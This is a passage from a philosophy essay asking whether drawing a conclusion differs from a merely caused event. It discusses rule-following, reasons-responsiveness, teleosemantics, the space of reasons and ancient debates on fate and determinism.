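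The double doesn't fit Broome's definition at first, because she just finds herself with a belief after the dizzy spell and no step seems right to her. But suppose the spell also leaves her with the impression that her conclusion follows by *modus ponens*, and she would still have this impression if she checked. She then seems to fit the definition, although she was only dizzy. Broome might answer that reasoning is an operation on the contents of one's beliefs, as he says in a longer work that Boghossian quotes. The spell doesn't operate on any contents. This is probably the right answer, but then "operating on contents" is what distinguishes Anna from her double, and it also needs explaining.

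Broome writes that the attitude of seeming right either consists in a complex disposition or shows itself in one. If it consists in the disposition, a calculator that recomputed its sums and withdrew those that came out differently would have at least part of what reasoning requires. If the disposition is only a sign of the attitude, the calculator could have the disposition without the attitude.

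Broome accepts that causal processes below the level of the person determine what seems right to someone, but he still thinks reasoning is something the person does. When you sign a letter, such processes determine exactly how your fingers move, but you are still the one who signs it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, argued in 1982 that a person's dispositions can't settle which rule the person is following. This challenges the view that following a rule is a matter of dispositions. Kripke attributed the argument, with some reservations, to Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail.

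Suppose Anna has never added numbers as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The skeptic continues that if she means now what she meant before, she should answer 5. The suggestion is crazy, but it isn't obvious which fact about Anna refutes it. Every sum she has done fits both functions. She may have told herself a general rule, such as "count the two heaps together", but the skeptic can reinterpret "count" too. The skeptic grants her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought, so forgetting isn't the problem. If nothing about her past settles what she meant then, what she means now is unsettled too.

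Dispositions seem to help, because Anna would have answered "125" even before anyone asked. Kripke made three objections:

- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Anna would die before she had finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A new version of quus could differ from plus for those numbers alone.
- People make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions fixed the rule, that answer would be correct by a rule of their own.
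- A disposition concerns what Anna *will* say, whereas the meaning of "plus" bears on what she *should* say.

The first two objections also apply to inference. Anna's record with *modus ponens* also fits a bent rule that differs from it for sentences too long for her ever to take in. The same problem is easier to see in a calculator, because its display can show only so many digits.

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by pointing out that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass would still be fragile on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Anna might likewise have a disposition to add enormous numbers. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same sort of glass, whereas Anna might need a brain the size of the universe to do the sums. With a brain like that, she could also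 beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would take that to show that she has the potential to be world champion.

In 2020 Jared Warren offered a more careful version, meant mainly to handle systematic error. On his view, Anna means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she has a stable disposition to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more attempts. The person who says 28 after a bad night then counts as making a mistake.

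Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, finds a gap in the requirement of stability. Imagine a rule that requires adding on most attempts but quadding (applying quus) on every prime-numbered attempt, such as the second, third, fifth and seventh. If Anna always gives the sum, she breaks this rule only on prime-numbered attempts. A quarter of the first hundred numbers are prime, but fewer than 8 percent of the first million are, and the proportion keeps shrinking toward zero. By Warren's measure, her answers therefore settle on this rule as well as on addition.

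Berg also questions what counts as interference. Anna's answers would be different without oxygen, so Warren needs to explain why a poisonous gas interferes with her thinking but oxygen doesn't. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human minds evolved, so the explanation depends on more than her present dispositions. Berg concludes that such theories assume a standard of correct use instead of explaining it.

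A defender of dispositions could borrow an idea from David Lewis, an American philosopher unrelated to the debate over C. S. Lewis's *Miracles*. David Lewis thought that adding is more natural than quadding, because it means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and is therefore a better candidate for what Anna intends. The idea handles both the original quus and the prime-numbered rule. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even so, this seems the most promising reply, since the skeptic's rules all contain a switch, and nothing in Anna corresponds to it.

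Broome doesn't solve the problem either. He defines an answer as right, relative to a rule, if it would generally keep seeming right when the person checked it. This definition handles slips, but not mistakes that survive every check or numbers too long for anyone to check. Pettit, in *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, judges that Broome helps explain what rules do in reasoning but doesn't answer the classic problem from Wittgenstein and Kripke.

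How much this matters for Anna and her double depends on how far one follows the skeptic. If the only doubt is whether Anna uses *modus ponens* or a bent version of it, the contrast between them is mostly unaffected, because both rules lead from her premises to her conclusion about the ferry and her double wasn't using either. But if there is no fact about what anyone means or believes, Anna has no premises. Kripke called the skeptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable". Anyone who thinks people believe things has to reject it, whether or not they accept determinism.

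### Causal terms and chance

None of these accounts explains in purely causal terms what makes something an inference. Boghossian treats following a rule as basic, and Wright relies on acting for a reason, which he says no naturalistic account has explained. Broome comes closest, but he needs the idea of something seeming right relative to a rule, and Kripke's problem is about which rule that is.

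The failure to find a definition is weak evidence that anything other than causes is involved. Philosophers have also failed to define a joke in terms of vibrating air, though telling one takes only vibrating air and people who can understand it. The failed definitions do show that "the premises caused the conclusion" leaves out something important about Anna. This counts against the view that her conclusion is just one more effect, like the rise in her blood sugar, but it doesn't show what has to be added.

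None of the accounts requires the step from premises to conclusion to be undetermined. Anna could follow a rule, find that her step seems right, or believe something for a reason even if the past fixed all of this. In Wright's account, accepting premises and drawing conclusions are so closely linked that a creature that routinely failed to draw the conclusions wouldn't have the beliefs at all.

Suppose an undetermined event in the double's brain controls whether the dizzy spell produces her belief about the ferry. She could then have failed to reach the conclusion given exactly the same past, but she still wouldn't have inferred it. Chance wouldn't help against Kripke's skeptic either, because an even chance of answering "125" or "5" doesn't settle whether Anna means plus or quus.

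Boghossian insists that reasoning is something a person does, not something that merely happens to them. Some philosophers believe that nobody really does a thing unless they could have refrained, so they would require Anna's conclusion to have been open until she drew it. They need a separate argument for that requirement, because Anna still differs from her double when both conclusions are determined.

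## Responding to reasons and getting things right

Suppose the radio had added that the ferry was out of service too. Anna would have dropped the idea of taking it and phoned to cancel her appointment. Her double might still have had the same dizzy spell and been just as sure that she must take the ferry. The two women reached the same belief on the actual morning, but they would have reached different beliefs if their reasons had been different.

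Philosophers use the term *reasons-responsiveness* for this disposition to judge or act differently when the reasons differ. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published the best-known theory of it in 1998. Their theory is about moral responsibility, but most of it can also serve as a test for acts of reason.

### Moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza apply their test to the "mechanism" behind an action, meaning the kind of process that leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation. Their *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of the 1998 book, starts from an earlier version of the test that required only weak responsiveness. A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible case, the person has sufficient reason to do something else and does it for that reason. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that this is too weak, because people who respond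 to reasons in a bizarre pattern would pass. But requiring people to do otherwise whenever they have sufficient reason to would be too strong. Someone who stays up to finish a film, knowing he ought to be asleep, would fail that test, though he plainly has a reason for staying up.

The moderate version separates recognizing reasons from acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the first ability with a $50 concert ticket. A buyer is receptive to reasons if she would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket. But suppose she would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, and has no explanation for the difference. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require "regular" receptivity, in which the cases where she would recognize a sufficient reason form an understandable pattern.

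For acting on reasons, they require only one possible case in which the same kind of mechanism operates and she recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They thought one case was enough because they believed that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them. Many commentators have rejected this, and it seems doubtful. A man who would put out his cigarette if he smelled gas may still be unable to put it out for the sake of his lungs.

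The test is compatible with determinism. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that other possible circumstances matter only because they help specify the dispositions at work in what actually happens. Sugar in a dry bowl is soluble even if the past guarantees that nobody will ever put it in water. Similarly, Anna can be disposed to change her plans if she hears that the ferry is out of service, even if the past guarantees that she won't hear this. Such dispositions help give a person what Fischer calls "guidance control", which he distinguishes from real access to more than one future.

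As a definition of acting for a reason, however, the test would be circular, because it includes the words "for that reason". Without those words, the double would count as responding to a reason even if, in some other case, she would have stayed home only because the news made her dizzy in a different way. It is also unclear how broadly to describe the mechanism. The double's brain as a whole responds to reasons very well, since she reasons normally for the rest of the day, but the dizzy spell doesn't. The spell is surely the right mechanism to pick, but we would naturally pick it because she wasn't reasoning during it, which is what we were supposed to learn from the test.

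Todd and Tognazzini object to the theory with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony recognizes that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognize that yours is. His mechanism passes the test, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. They suggest requiring that the agent be able to recognize the reason that actually counts against the act. This may be right about blame, but an act of reason doesn't require it. Tony slapped you for a reason, though a bad one, and people with large blind spots still reason.

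### Rain, digestion and thermostats

Rain depends on its circumstances, since in colder air it would have been snow. But it is hard to think of a case where the rain itself has sufficient reason to stop. Guests at an outdoor wedding have reason to want it to stop, but their reason does not affect the rain.

Digestion is harder to distinguish from responding to reasons. If Anna has a fatty breakfast, her gallbladder releases more bile and her stomach empties more slowly than if she has dry toast. These adjustments are useful and follow an understandable pattern. If sensitivity to circumstances were enough for responding to reasons, digestion would count too.

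A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that. Given what the owner wants, the cold is a good reason for heating the room, so the thermostat responds to something that is a reason. But it would also heat the house with every window open, or while the family was away for a month. A more complex model could detect open windows or an empty house. A defender of parity might say that Anna is a thermostat with many sensors, and that she differs from the simple model only in complexity.

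This leaves out how Anna deals with things nobody has provided for. Suppose the announcer mentions that a film crew has hired the ferry until evening. She has never come across this before and has no detector for film crews, but she sees at once that she can't count on the ferry. The news matters to her plan because of what it implies together with her other beliefs. Adding a window sensor to a thermostat gives it another trigger, but none of its triggers works by implying anything, however many it has. Perhaps a sufficiently elaborate machine could do what Anna does, but it would then be drawing on what its information implies, and needing complicated machinery to do this doesn't make it unimportant.

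### The wasp at the burrow

A famous story about a digger wasp is supposed to show how mechanical an apparently intelligent animal can be. The wasp paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look around, and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. In one trial this happened forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name *Sphex*, for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical in this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to describe the fear that humans may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

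*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and shows that later writers left out much of the evidence. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But he also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham reported a wasp of a related species that did the same on the fifth trial. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated their visit to the burrow every time, ten broke the pattern, and the other nine gave up the search or failed to finish for other reasons.

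Going back into the burrow may also be more sensible than it looks. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn around so they can grab the prey and pull it in. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to the risk of prey getting stuck. Another species looks after several nests at once. After inspecting a nest once, it adjusts how many caterpillars it brings there, even the next day. Keijzer suggests that the forty-trial story survives partly because people can use it to argue either for or against a deep difference between human and insect minds.

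The fuller evidence makes it hard to say whether the wasp responds to reasons. A wasp that drags the cricket in on the fifth trial may have registered that the cricket keeps moving, or her urge to check may have worn off, and we can't tell which from the number of trials. A man who goes back to the kitchen forty times to make sure the stove is off usually knows that it is off and that he has no reason to look again. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he is receptive to the reason to stop but doesn't react to it. He repeats himself like the wasp in the story, but he can see what is wrong with doing so. None of these experiments shows that a wasp can see this, even one that soon stops checking.

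### Responding to reasons as reasons

McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, distinguishes between responding to something that is a reason and responding to it *as* a reason. An animal that runs from a predator does the first. Danger is a good reason to run, and we understand the animal's flight partly by seeing that it makes sense. To respond to the danger as a reason, the animal would have to be able to step back from its inclination to run, ask whether it should be so inclined, and conclude that it should. McDowell thinks this takes language. Someone who can say how things are can step back from a fact and ask whether it really is a reason for what it inclines them to do.

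Ben stepped back in this way when he doubted the radio. Anna didn't, but if he had asked her whether the news might be a day old, she would have understood why it mattered. McDowell's condition is about what a thinker can do, so it doesn't require an extra thought in every inference, as some versions of the taking condition do. Even Luke, the boy playing hide-and-seek, could meet it without having the concept of a reason. If another child said that Drew might have left his bicycle there as a trick, Luke would see that Drew could be behind the tree after all.

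Digestion doesn't meet this condition. One can call the fat in Anna's breakfast a reason for her gallbladder to release bile, but the gallbladder can't consider whether it is a good reason, just as a thermostat can't consider whether to heat an empty house. Almost everything responds to its circumstances to some degree, but far fewer things can question their own responses. Anna can, which is why we argue with her about the bridge.

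McDowell thinks this ability has precursors in animals without language, which already have goals and are aware of their surroundings. He considers the question of whether they have concepts partly a matter of terminology. He also says that stepping back gives the agent a kind of freedom, because it is then up to her whether to act. Whether this freedom requires more than one possible outcome is a separate question. A person who raises a doubt and settles it has examined her reasons, even if the past determined how she would settle it.

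### Errors in a healthy brain

When Ben doubted the radio, he was doubting whether the bridge really was closed. A belief can be mistaken even when nothing is wrong in the body. If the station is repeating yesterday's news, Anna's ears and brain may work exactly as they would have with fresh news, and no doctor could find her mistake by examining her. Rain can't be mistaken, and digestion goes wrong only when something in the body does, such as when the stomach makes too little acid.

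A belief can also be true but badly supported. If Anna ignores her suspicion that the news is old, she is careless even if the bridge is closed, and a medical examination wouldn't reveal her carelessness either.

Vogt argues that the hard puzzle for the Stoics was how such standards could apply to bodies at all, since it is not clear how a movement of warm breath can be rash. The puzzle concerns ordinary people, who are able to reason but often do it badly. It doesn't arise in the same way for other animals, or for the gods and the wise. A dog carrying a stick may be trying to do well, but it doesn't assent to anything, so it can't assent too hastily. The gods and the wise have perfect reason, which never falls short of what it prescribes.

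The Stoics could say that a rash assent is one that a wise person would not have given. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the wise person's mind should be the standard for Anna's. To explain that, they would have to appeal to the divine reason that both minds are part of, and someone who doesn't believe in divine reason needs a different explanation. Giving up determinism wouldn't help, because a movement that the past did not determine is no easier to describe as rash than one that it did.

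### Standards from functions

One modern response begins with biology. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that what something is for depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts pumped, which helped to spread the genes that build hearts today. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this history, so it still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

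Roughly, on Millikan's definition, an item has the function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier items that did that thing and it exists partly because they did. An item can also get a function from whatever produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the pattern on an octopus's skin. The pattern may be new, but it has the function of hiding the octopus against the seabed it is on now, because the mechanism that made the pattern has the function of hiding the octopus. A new belief could get its function in a similar way.

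This already separates digestion from rain. Millikan points out that clouds produce rain in the water cycle but have no purpose. A cloud that sheds no rain hasn't failed at anything, whereas a stomach that doesn't break down food has. The past may have determined both events, and the difference between them isn't one of complexity or place.

Explaining truth in terms of functions requires an account of what a belief is about. A list of what causes the belief isn't enough, because it doesn't show which of the causes are the wrong ones. On the simplest causal theory, a belief is about whatever causes it. Suppose that a small fox causes Joan to believe that she sees a cat. On this theory her belief must be about cats or small foxes, so it is true. Every other mistaken belief would count as true for the same reason.

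The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Smoke that indicates a fire can't be wrong, because without a fire it wouldn't indicate one. But something whose function is to indicate fires can fail to do so. Dretske tested the idea against the example of certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets guide them down into mud with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake that occurs in nature, but it is one only if the magnets' function is to indicate the mud. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic north, they worked correctly.

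In 1986 Dretske tried to solve this by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. He later gave this up as a general condition, but Anna meets it. She can find out that the bridge is closed from the radio, a text message or a line of stopped cars, and she could learn to recognize new signs that it is closed. So it would be odd to say that her belief is about any one of these signals rather than about the bridge.

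Millikan's account of content depends instead on how a signal is used. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means that there is danger at that place and time, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. A beaver that mistakes a floating log for a predator and slaps the water gives a false signal, even though nothing in the beaver is broken. The theory can therefore explain how Anna can be wrong even when her brain is working properly.

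Millikan's theory also implies that an exact copy of Anna, formed by chance from scattered molecules, would have no beliefs about the bridge, because it would have no history of selection or learning. For the same reason, its heart would not have the function of pumping. Yet the copy would listen to the radio, put on a coat and walk to the landing. Millikan accepts that it would have no beliefs, comparing it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. Some defenders of the theory reply that it is only about what beliefs are in the actual world, where no such copies exist. Even so, it is hard to believe that someone who could discuss the ferry timetable with you would have no thoughts.

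Other critics complain that the theory implies there are representations almost everywhere, even in bacteria and plants. Nobody has yet shown in detail how it would explain thoughts about quarks or democracy, though the same is true of rival theories.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of this view regard functions as descriptive. A heart can have the function of pumping without it following that the heart *ought* to pump. This is the view's most important limitation for Vogt's puzzle. If inference has the function of leading from truths to further truths, then a careless inference may fail to do what inference is for. This explains one sense in which a bodily process can go wrong, but not why Anna should have been more careful, unless we add that she ought to reason in the way that became her brain's function through her ancestors' success.

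### The space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), thought it a mistake to seek this kind of derivation. When we say that Anna *knows* the bridge is closed, he argued, we are placing her state in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people can defend their claims when challenged, rather than describing it empirically. He believed that no one could fully analyze facts about knowledge into facts of other kinds, much as some philosophers think that no one can define "good" in terms of what people happen to desire.

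A thermostat may register the temperature more reliably than any human being, but it doesn't know that the room is cold. Sellars thought that knowledge from observation requires both reliability and an awareness of one's own reliability. A person who is asked how she knows that a scarf is green can say that the light is good and that she can tell green when she sees it. McDowell stresses that she doesn't infer the color from these facts, though they support her claim. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks she doesn't need to be aware of her own reliability, as long as somebody else can vouch for it. On either view, calling something knowledge involves more than saying that the world regularly causes it.

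McDowell extends the idea from knowledge to thoughts and judgments in general. When we explain Anna's conclusion by her reasons, we show that it made sense for her to think it. In mechanics, we explain a falling raindrop by showing that it moved as such things regularly do. He once wrote as if these were the only two kinds of explanation, but now thinks that was a mistake, since biology needn't explain things as physics does. This leaves room for explaining digestion by its function, without attributing reasons to the stomach.

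This view is compatible with determinism because it doesn't require reasons to fill a gap in the causal order. Anna's conclusion can be well supported even if the past and the laws of nature fix it. But the view describes the special position of judgment better than it explains it. Saying that things in the space of reasons can't be analyzed into anything else doesn't explain how a world of bodies came to contain them. Millikan tries to explain this, but her standards may be too thin, while Sellars and McDowell take the right standards as given.

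### Whether standards are only a way of talking

Sellars writes of "placing" a state among reasons, which may suggest that we supply the reasons. A defender of parity could then argue that nature contains only movements, some in clouds and some in brains, and that people call some of the brain movements correct because it is convenient.

People did decide what the word "closed" means, and they could have used another word. But given that meaning, they don't get to decide whether the bridge is closed. If everyone in town agreed to call it open, Anna would still have to stop her car at the barrier. McDowell makes a similar point about Sellars's talk of "empirical description", which he considers unfortunate. Facts about what people know and think are still facts, even if no description in terms of physics can replace them.

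Dennett's work gives the objection a more careful form. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, introduces it with the example of a smoke alarm. Someone who predicts that the alarm will go off in smoke, knowing only that it was designed to, is taking what Dennett calls the *design stance*. Someone who predicts what Anna will do by assuming that she is rational and asking what would make sense given her beliefs and desires is taking the *intentional stance*. For Dennett, anything whose behavior fits this pattern well enough is an intentional system, whether it works by consulting a gigantic table of responses or by processing sentences in its head. There is always some freedom in how to interpret it.

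The intentional stance is more useful for some things than for others. This matters because we can take it even toward a thermostat and say that it "thinks" the room is cold. If that were enough to make something a judge of temperature, Anna's judgments might be no more real than the thermostat's. But saying that a thermostat "thinks" only restates what it is designed to do, and asking what a cloud wants wouldn't help a forecaster predict anything she couldn't already predict from the air pressure. Taking the stance toward Anna lets her sister predict that she will take the ferry, bring a book and avoid the lower deck, without knowing anything about nerve cells. Something about Anna must explain why this works so well.

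Millikan argues that Anna's history explains why she behaves rationally. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, we can infer that Johnny, one of them, was too, but this doesn't explain why he was. Similarly, saying that Anna's behavior fits a rational pattern, and that her next act will too, doesn't explain why she behaves rationally. It doesn't even give us a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Suppose you see a corner of a sheet of paper with ink marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had made it as a map. In Millikan's view, we expect people to go on being rational because we assume that selection made them so. The intentional stance would then depend on facts about design.

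Dennett accepts more of this than the objection requires. In a passage Millikan quotes, he compares a believer with sawdust for a brain to a magnet without the usual inner alignment. Both are logically possible, but finding either would wreck the theory. He and Millikan disagree mainly about how exact the contents of minds are. He thinks interpretation as a whole is never completely fixed, whereas she thinks any vagueness is local. A frog's state, for example, might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". None of these readings makes it about the bridge, so some vagueness doesn't leave us free to interpret the state however we like.

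The design history explains why people are predictable, and it gives a sense in which they can make mistakes. It may also explain why Anna ought to weigh her evidence, but that part of Vogt's puzzle remains open. Even so, the claim that all correctness depends on an interpreter faces a problem. Taking the intentional stance toward Anna means judging that her behavior fits a certain pattern, and this judgment can be mistaken, as it would be about an actor rehearsing a part. If its correctness depended only on how a further interpreter chose to talk, the correctness of that interpreter's judgment would depend on yet another interpreter, and so on without end.

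## Whether an act of reason needs more than one possible outcome

Many philosophers think that people really make up their minds only if they could have reached a different conclusion or none. On this view, Anna made up her mind about the ferry only if, with exactly the same past and laws of nature, she could have failed to reach the conclusion she did. It isn't enough that different news would have led her to a different conclusion, since that can be true in a deterministic world. If these philosophers are right, no determined process is an act of reason, however well it responds to reasons.

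### Alexander on the point of deliberating

Alexander held this view, and his main argument for it comes in chapter 11 of the *Traité du destin*:

1. Nature does nothing in vain when it gives a creature something essential.
2. The ability to deliberate is essential to human beings, not a by-product.
3. If causes laid down in advance fixed everything people do, people would deliberate in vain.

Therefore such causes don't fix everything people do.

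Alexander's opponents accepted the principle that nature does nothing in vain, so the argument depends on premise 3. Alexander supported it by listing things nobody deliberates about: eternal truths, whatever plainly happens by necessity, whatever depends on someone else, and things it is too late to do. People would gain nothing from deliberating about these except having deliberated. When people do deliberate, they hope to do what reason prefers instead of what their first impression suggested. But Alexander argued that if people acted the way fire heats or a cylinder rolls, they would have to do exactly the same thing after deliberating as they would have done without it.

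This last step is a mistake. Suppose ferries leave at ten and at eleven, and both arrive before noon. Anna first thinks of having another coffee and taking the later one. Then she realizes that everyone will come to the landing because the bridge is closed, so she decides on the ten o'clock ferry. Even if the past fixed both her deliberation and her decision, it doesn't follow that she would have made the same decision without deliberating. She would have had another coffee and planned to take the eleven o'clock ferry. She got from deliberating what Alexander says people hope to get from it.

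Hildebrandt classes this argument as a version of the lazy argument, with deliberation in place of action. He thinks Chrysippus's answer about co-fated events probably rebuts it, since Anna's deliberation is one of the causes of her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone considering a job offer in an unclear situation will probably decide better by weighing the pros and cons than by acting on impulse.

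Alexander also considers how things look to the person deliberating. In chapter 12 he points out that everyone who deliberates asks whether to do a thing or its opposite, even someone who professes that everything is fated. People also regret what they have done and ask for advice. He finds it absurd to suppose that nature deceives the whole human race about having such choices. Van Inwagen gives a modern example in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). A man in a room with two doors believes that one of them is locked, but doesn't know which. He can't deliberate about which door to leave by, only about which to try. Van Inwagen concludes that anyone who deliberates believes that more than one course is open to him.

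But Anna's ferries differ from the locked door, which stays shut even if the man chooses it. If she chose the eleven o'clock ferry, she would be on board at eleven. To deliberate sensibly, she needs to think that either choice would take effect, and she can't already be certain which one she will make. Both conditions can hold in a deterministic world, so she need not be deceived.

Aristotelians also disagreed about how much deliberation has to do with opposites. *La causa de la acción humana según Alejandro de Afrodisia* (Natali 2009) compares Alexander with an earlier commentator, Aspasius. The Greek word for choice, *prohairesis*, begins with a prefix that can mean "before" or "in preference to". Aspasius understood it as "before" and thought of deliberation as planning. In his example, a general who wants to win judges that cavalry would be the easiest and safest means, works out that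 he needs money to get enough horsemen, and sees that he can get it from his fellow citizens. Alexander understood the prefix as "in preference to" and stressed the choice between alternatives.

Aspasius agreed with Alexander that deliberation disproves fate, but his example of the general doesn't depend on that claim. The general is plainly reasoning, because he takes each step for the sake of the goal he started from. The steps would fit together equally well whether or not he could have dropped the whole plan, given exactly the same past.

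Hildebrandt thinks that Alexander has one better argument, in chapter 21, that disbelieving determinism is safer than believing it. If determinism is true, people lose nothing by disbelieving it, since fate will work through them anyway, but if it is false, believing it may make them lazy. Even if this is good advice, it isn't evidence that determinism is false or that a determined person can't reason.

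### People who cannot do otherwise

The Stoics also offered the wise person as a counterexample to the demand for alternatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a father has promised his daughter a piece of cake if she finishes her dinner, and she does. If there were a small chance that he would pretend the cake was missing and eat it himself, something would be wrong with him. A truly good father can't do this, and the Stoics saw no reason to praise him any less for that.

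The example is about virtue, but the same is true of reasoning. Suppose a shopper fully understands why eight euros won't cover a ten-euro bill. If she could still conclude, with exactly the same understanding, that she was due change, that possibility would be a weakness in her reasoning.

Alexander agreed that virtuous people can't bring themselves to do anything vicious, but he thought they still have alternatives. Several actions are often compatible with virtue, and there may be some leeway in how to perform the one it requires. The father might serve the cake in the kitchen or the garden, for instance. This leeway exists, but it covers only what the father's reasons leave undecided, so it is an odd place to look for the essence of reason. Alexander also held that virtuous people could once have failed to become virtuous. That may matter for praise, but the father's reason for serving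 the cake is his promise, however he came to be a man who keeps promises.

Bastia Fazzo, in *La délibération chez Alexandre d'Aphrodise et le problème du déterminisme*, reads Alexander as defending real alternatives within a causally ordered nature, not absolute indeterminacy. She compares him with Roman jurists of his time. Papinian, for example, held that someone who had accepted an inheritance out of fear could still refuse it. The comparison helps explain why alternatives seemed so important to Alexander. But the jurists were deciding who should answer for an act, and the frightened heir had acted for a reason whether or not the law held him to his acceptance.

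### What chance would add

The Stoic principle that identical causes always have the same results is also a general objection to there being more than one possible outcome. Alexander reports in chapter 22 of *On Fate* that the Stoics thought any exception would be motion without a cause (reproduced in Sorabji, *Alexandre de Afrodísias*).

Alexander answered in chapter 15 that an action can have its cause in the person instead of outside. Just as nobody looks beyond the earth's own weight to explain why it moves downward, he argued, we shouldn't look beyond human beings to explain what they do. He added that people don't always choose alike in the same circumstances, because they sometimes aim at what is noble, sometimes at what is pleasant and sometimes at what is useful. Natali explains that for Alexander deliberation starts a new chain of efficient causes, the kind that set things moving.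 Deliberation still has a cause, the end that attracts the person, but ends don't necessitate as efficient causes do.

This works against someone who thinks that outside circumstances alone determine what people do. A related text in the *Mantissa*, a collection of short works that may not all be Alexander's own, describes cases where all the *external* circumstances are similar. But the Stoic principle also covers Anna's state of mind, including her aims. If she wants coffee on Monday and a good seat on Tuesday, a Stoic would expect her to take different ferries. In the hard case, her aims, her beliefs and the strength of her desires are all the same. If she could still choose either ferry, none of these would explain why she chose one rather than the other.

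Although van Inwagen believes that free will requires indeterminism, he illustrated the randomness objection by imagining that God repeatedly returns the world to the moment just before a decision. In some replays Anna chooses the ten o'clock ferry and in others the eleven o'clock one, after exactly the same thoughts. Her choice in the next replay therefore seems to be a matter of chance.

Defenders of alternatives can reply that a cause need not necessitate its effect, as Anscombe argued in a 1971 lecture. Anna's worry about the crowd may cause her to take the early ferry in some replays, and her wish for coffee may cause her to wait in the others. If so, she acts for a reason either way, and the randomness objection can't show that an undetermined choice is never an act of reason. But on this reply, a choice is an act of reason because of its connection with the reason behind it. The possibility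 of choosing otherwise doesn't contribute to that connection, and a determined choice can have it too.

The swerve is the most vulnerable to the objection. In the Logic Museum's text of *On Fate*, Cicero says Epicurus proposed that atoms move sideways by the smallest possible distance, without anything striking them, so that their natural motion would not control the mind. Cicero complains that this is motion without a cause. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, saw evidence of such free movement in racehorses, which surge forward a moment after the starting gates open. He thought the mind needed that time to set the body moving.

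The delay suggests that horses start their own movements, but not that atoms swerve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has decided to accept a job and is about to pick up the phone when some atoms in his mind swerve and he bursts into a Queen song. The singing isn't a better example of reasoning than the phone call would have been. On another interpretation, the swerve only keeps statements about the future from being true in advance and plays no part in producing actions. The randomness objection doesn't apply to this interpretation, but the swerve no longer helps to explain reasoning either.

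Carneades thought that the Epicureans could have defended themselves better without the swerve, by saying that the mind has a voluntary motion of its own, whose nature is to be in our power and obey us. He also argued that events can't all have antecedent causes. If they did, all events would be so closely connected that everything would happen by necessity and nothing would be in our power, but something is in our power. He accepted that this limits prophecy. Even Apollo couldn't have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father, since nothing in nature yet made it necessary.

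Carneades' comparison between the will and a falling atom creates a problem for him. An atom's weight explains why it falls down rather than up because it leaves the atom no alternative. If the nature of Anna's mind likewise leaves her no alternative to the early ferry, Carneades' comparison amounts to the same thing as Chrysippus's cylinder. If it leaves both ferries open, it explains why she makes some decision, but not why she makes this one. Saying that the motion "obeys" her doesn't help, because giving the order would be another voluntary motion.

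Plotinus mostly avoids the objection because he rules out causeless movements of the soul. In *Fate*, the individual soul is a first cause, but inside a body it has to compromise with its surroundings. A lesser soul gives in to desire and rage, while a nobler one changes its surroundings more than they change it. A soul's acts are fully its own only when it follows its own reason. Otherwise it is responding to a stimulus, and its act is closer to something that happens to it.

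Plotinus avoids randomness, but he also gives up alternative possibilities, since he thinks that people who know what is best can't choose anything worse. He cares about where an act comes from, not whether another was possible. He has more difficulty with bad reasoning. If Anna carelessly draws a conclusion from old news, he would have to say that her carelessness happened to her soul, whereas we criticize her for it because she was the one reasoning.

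### Kant and the turnspit

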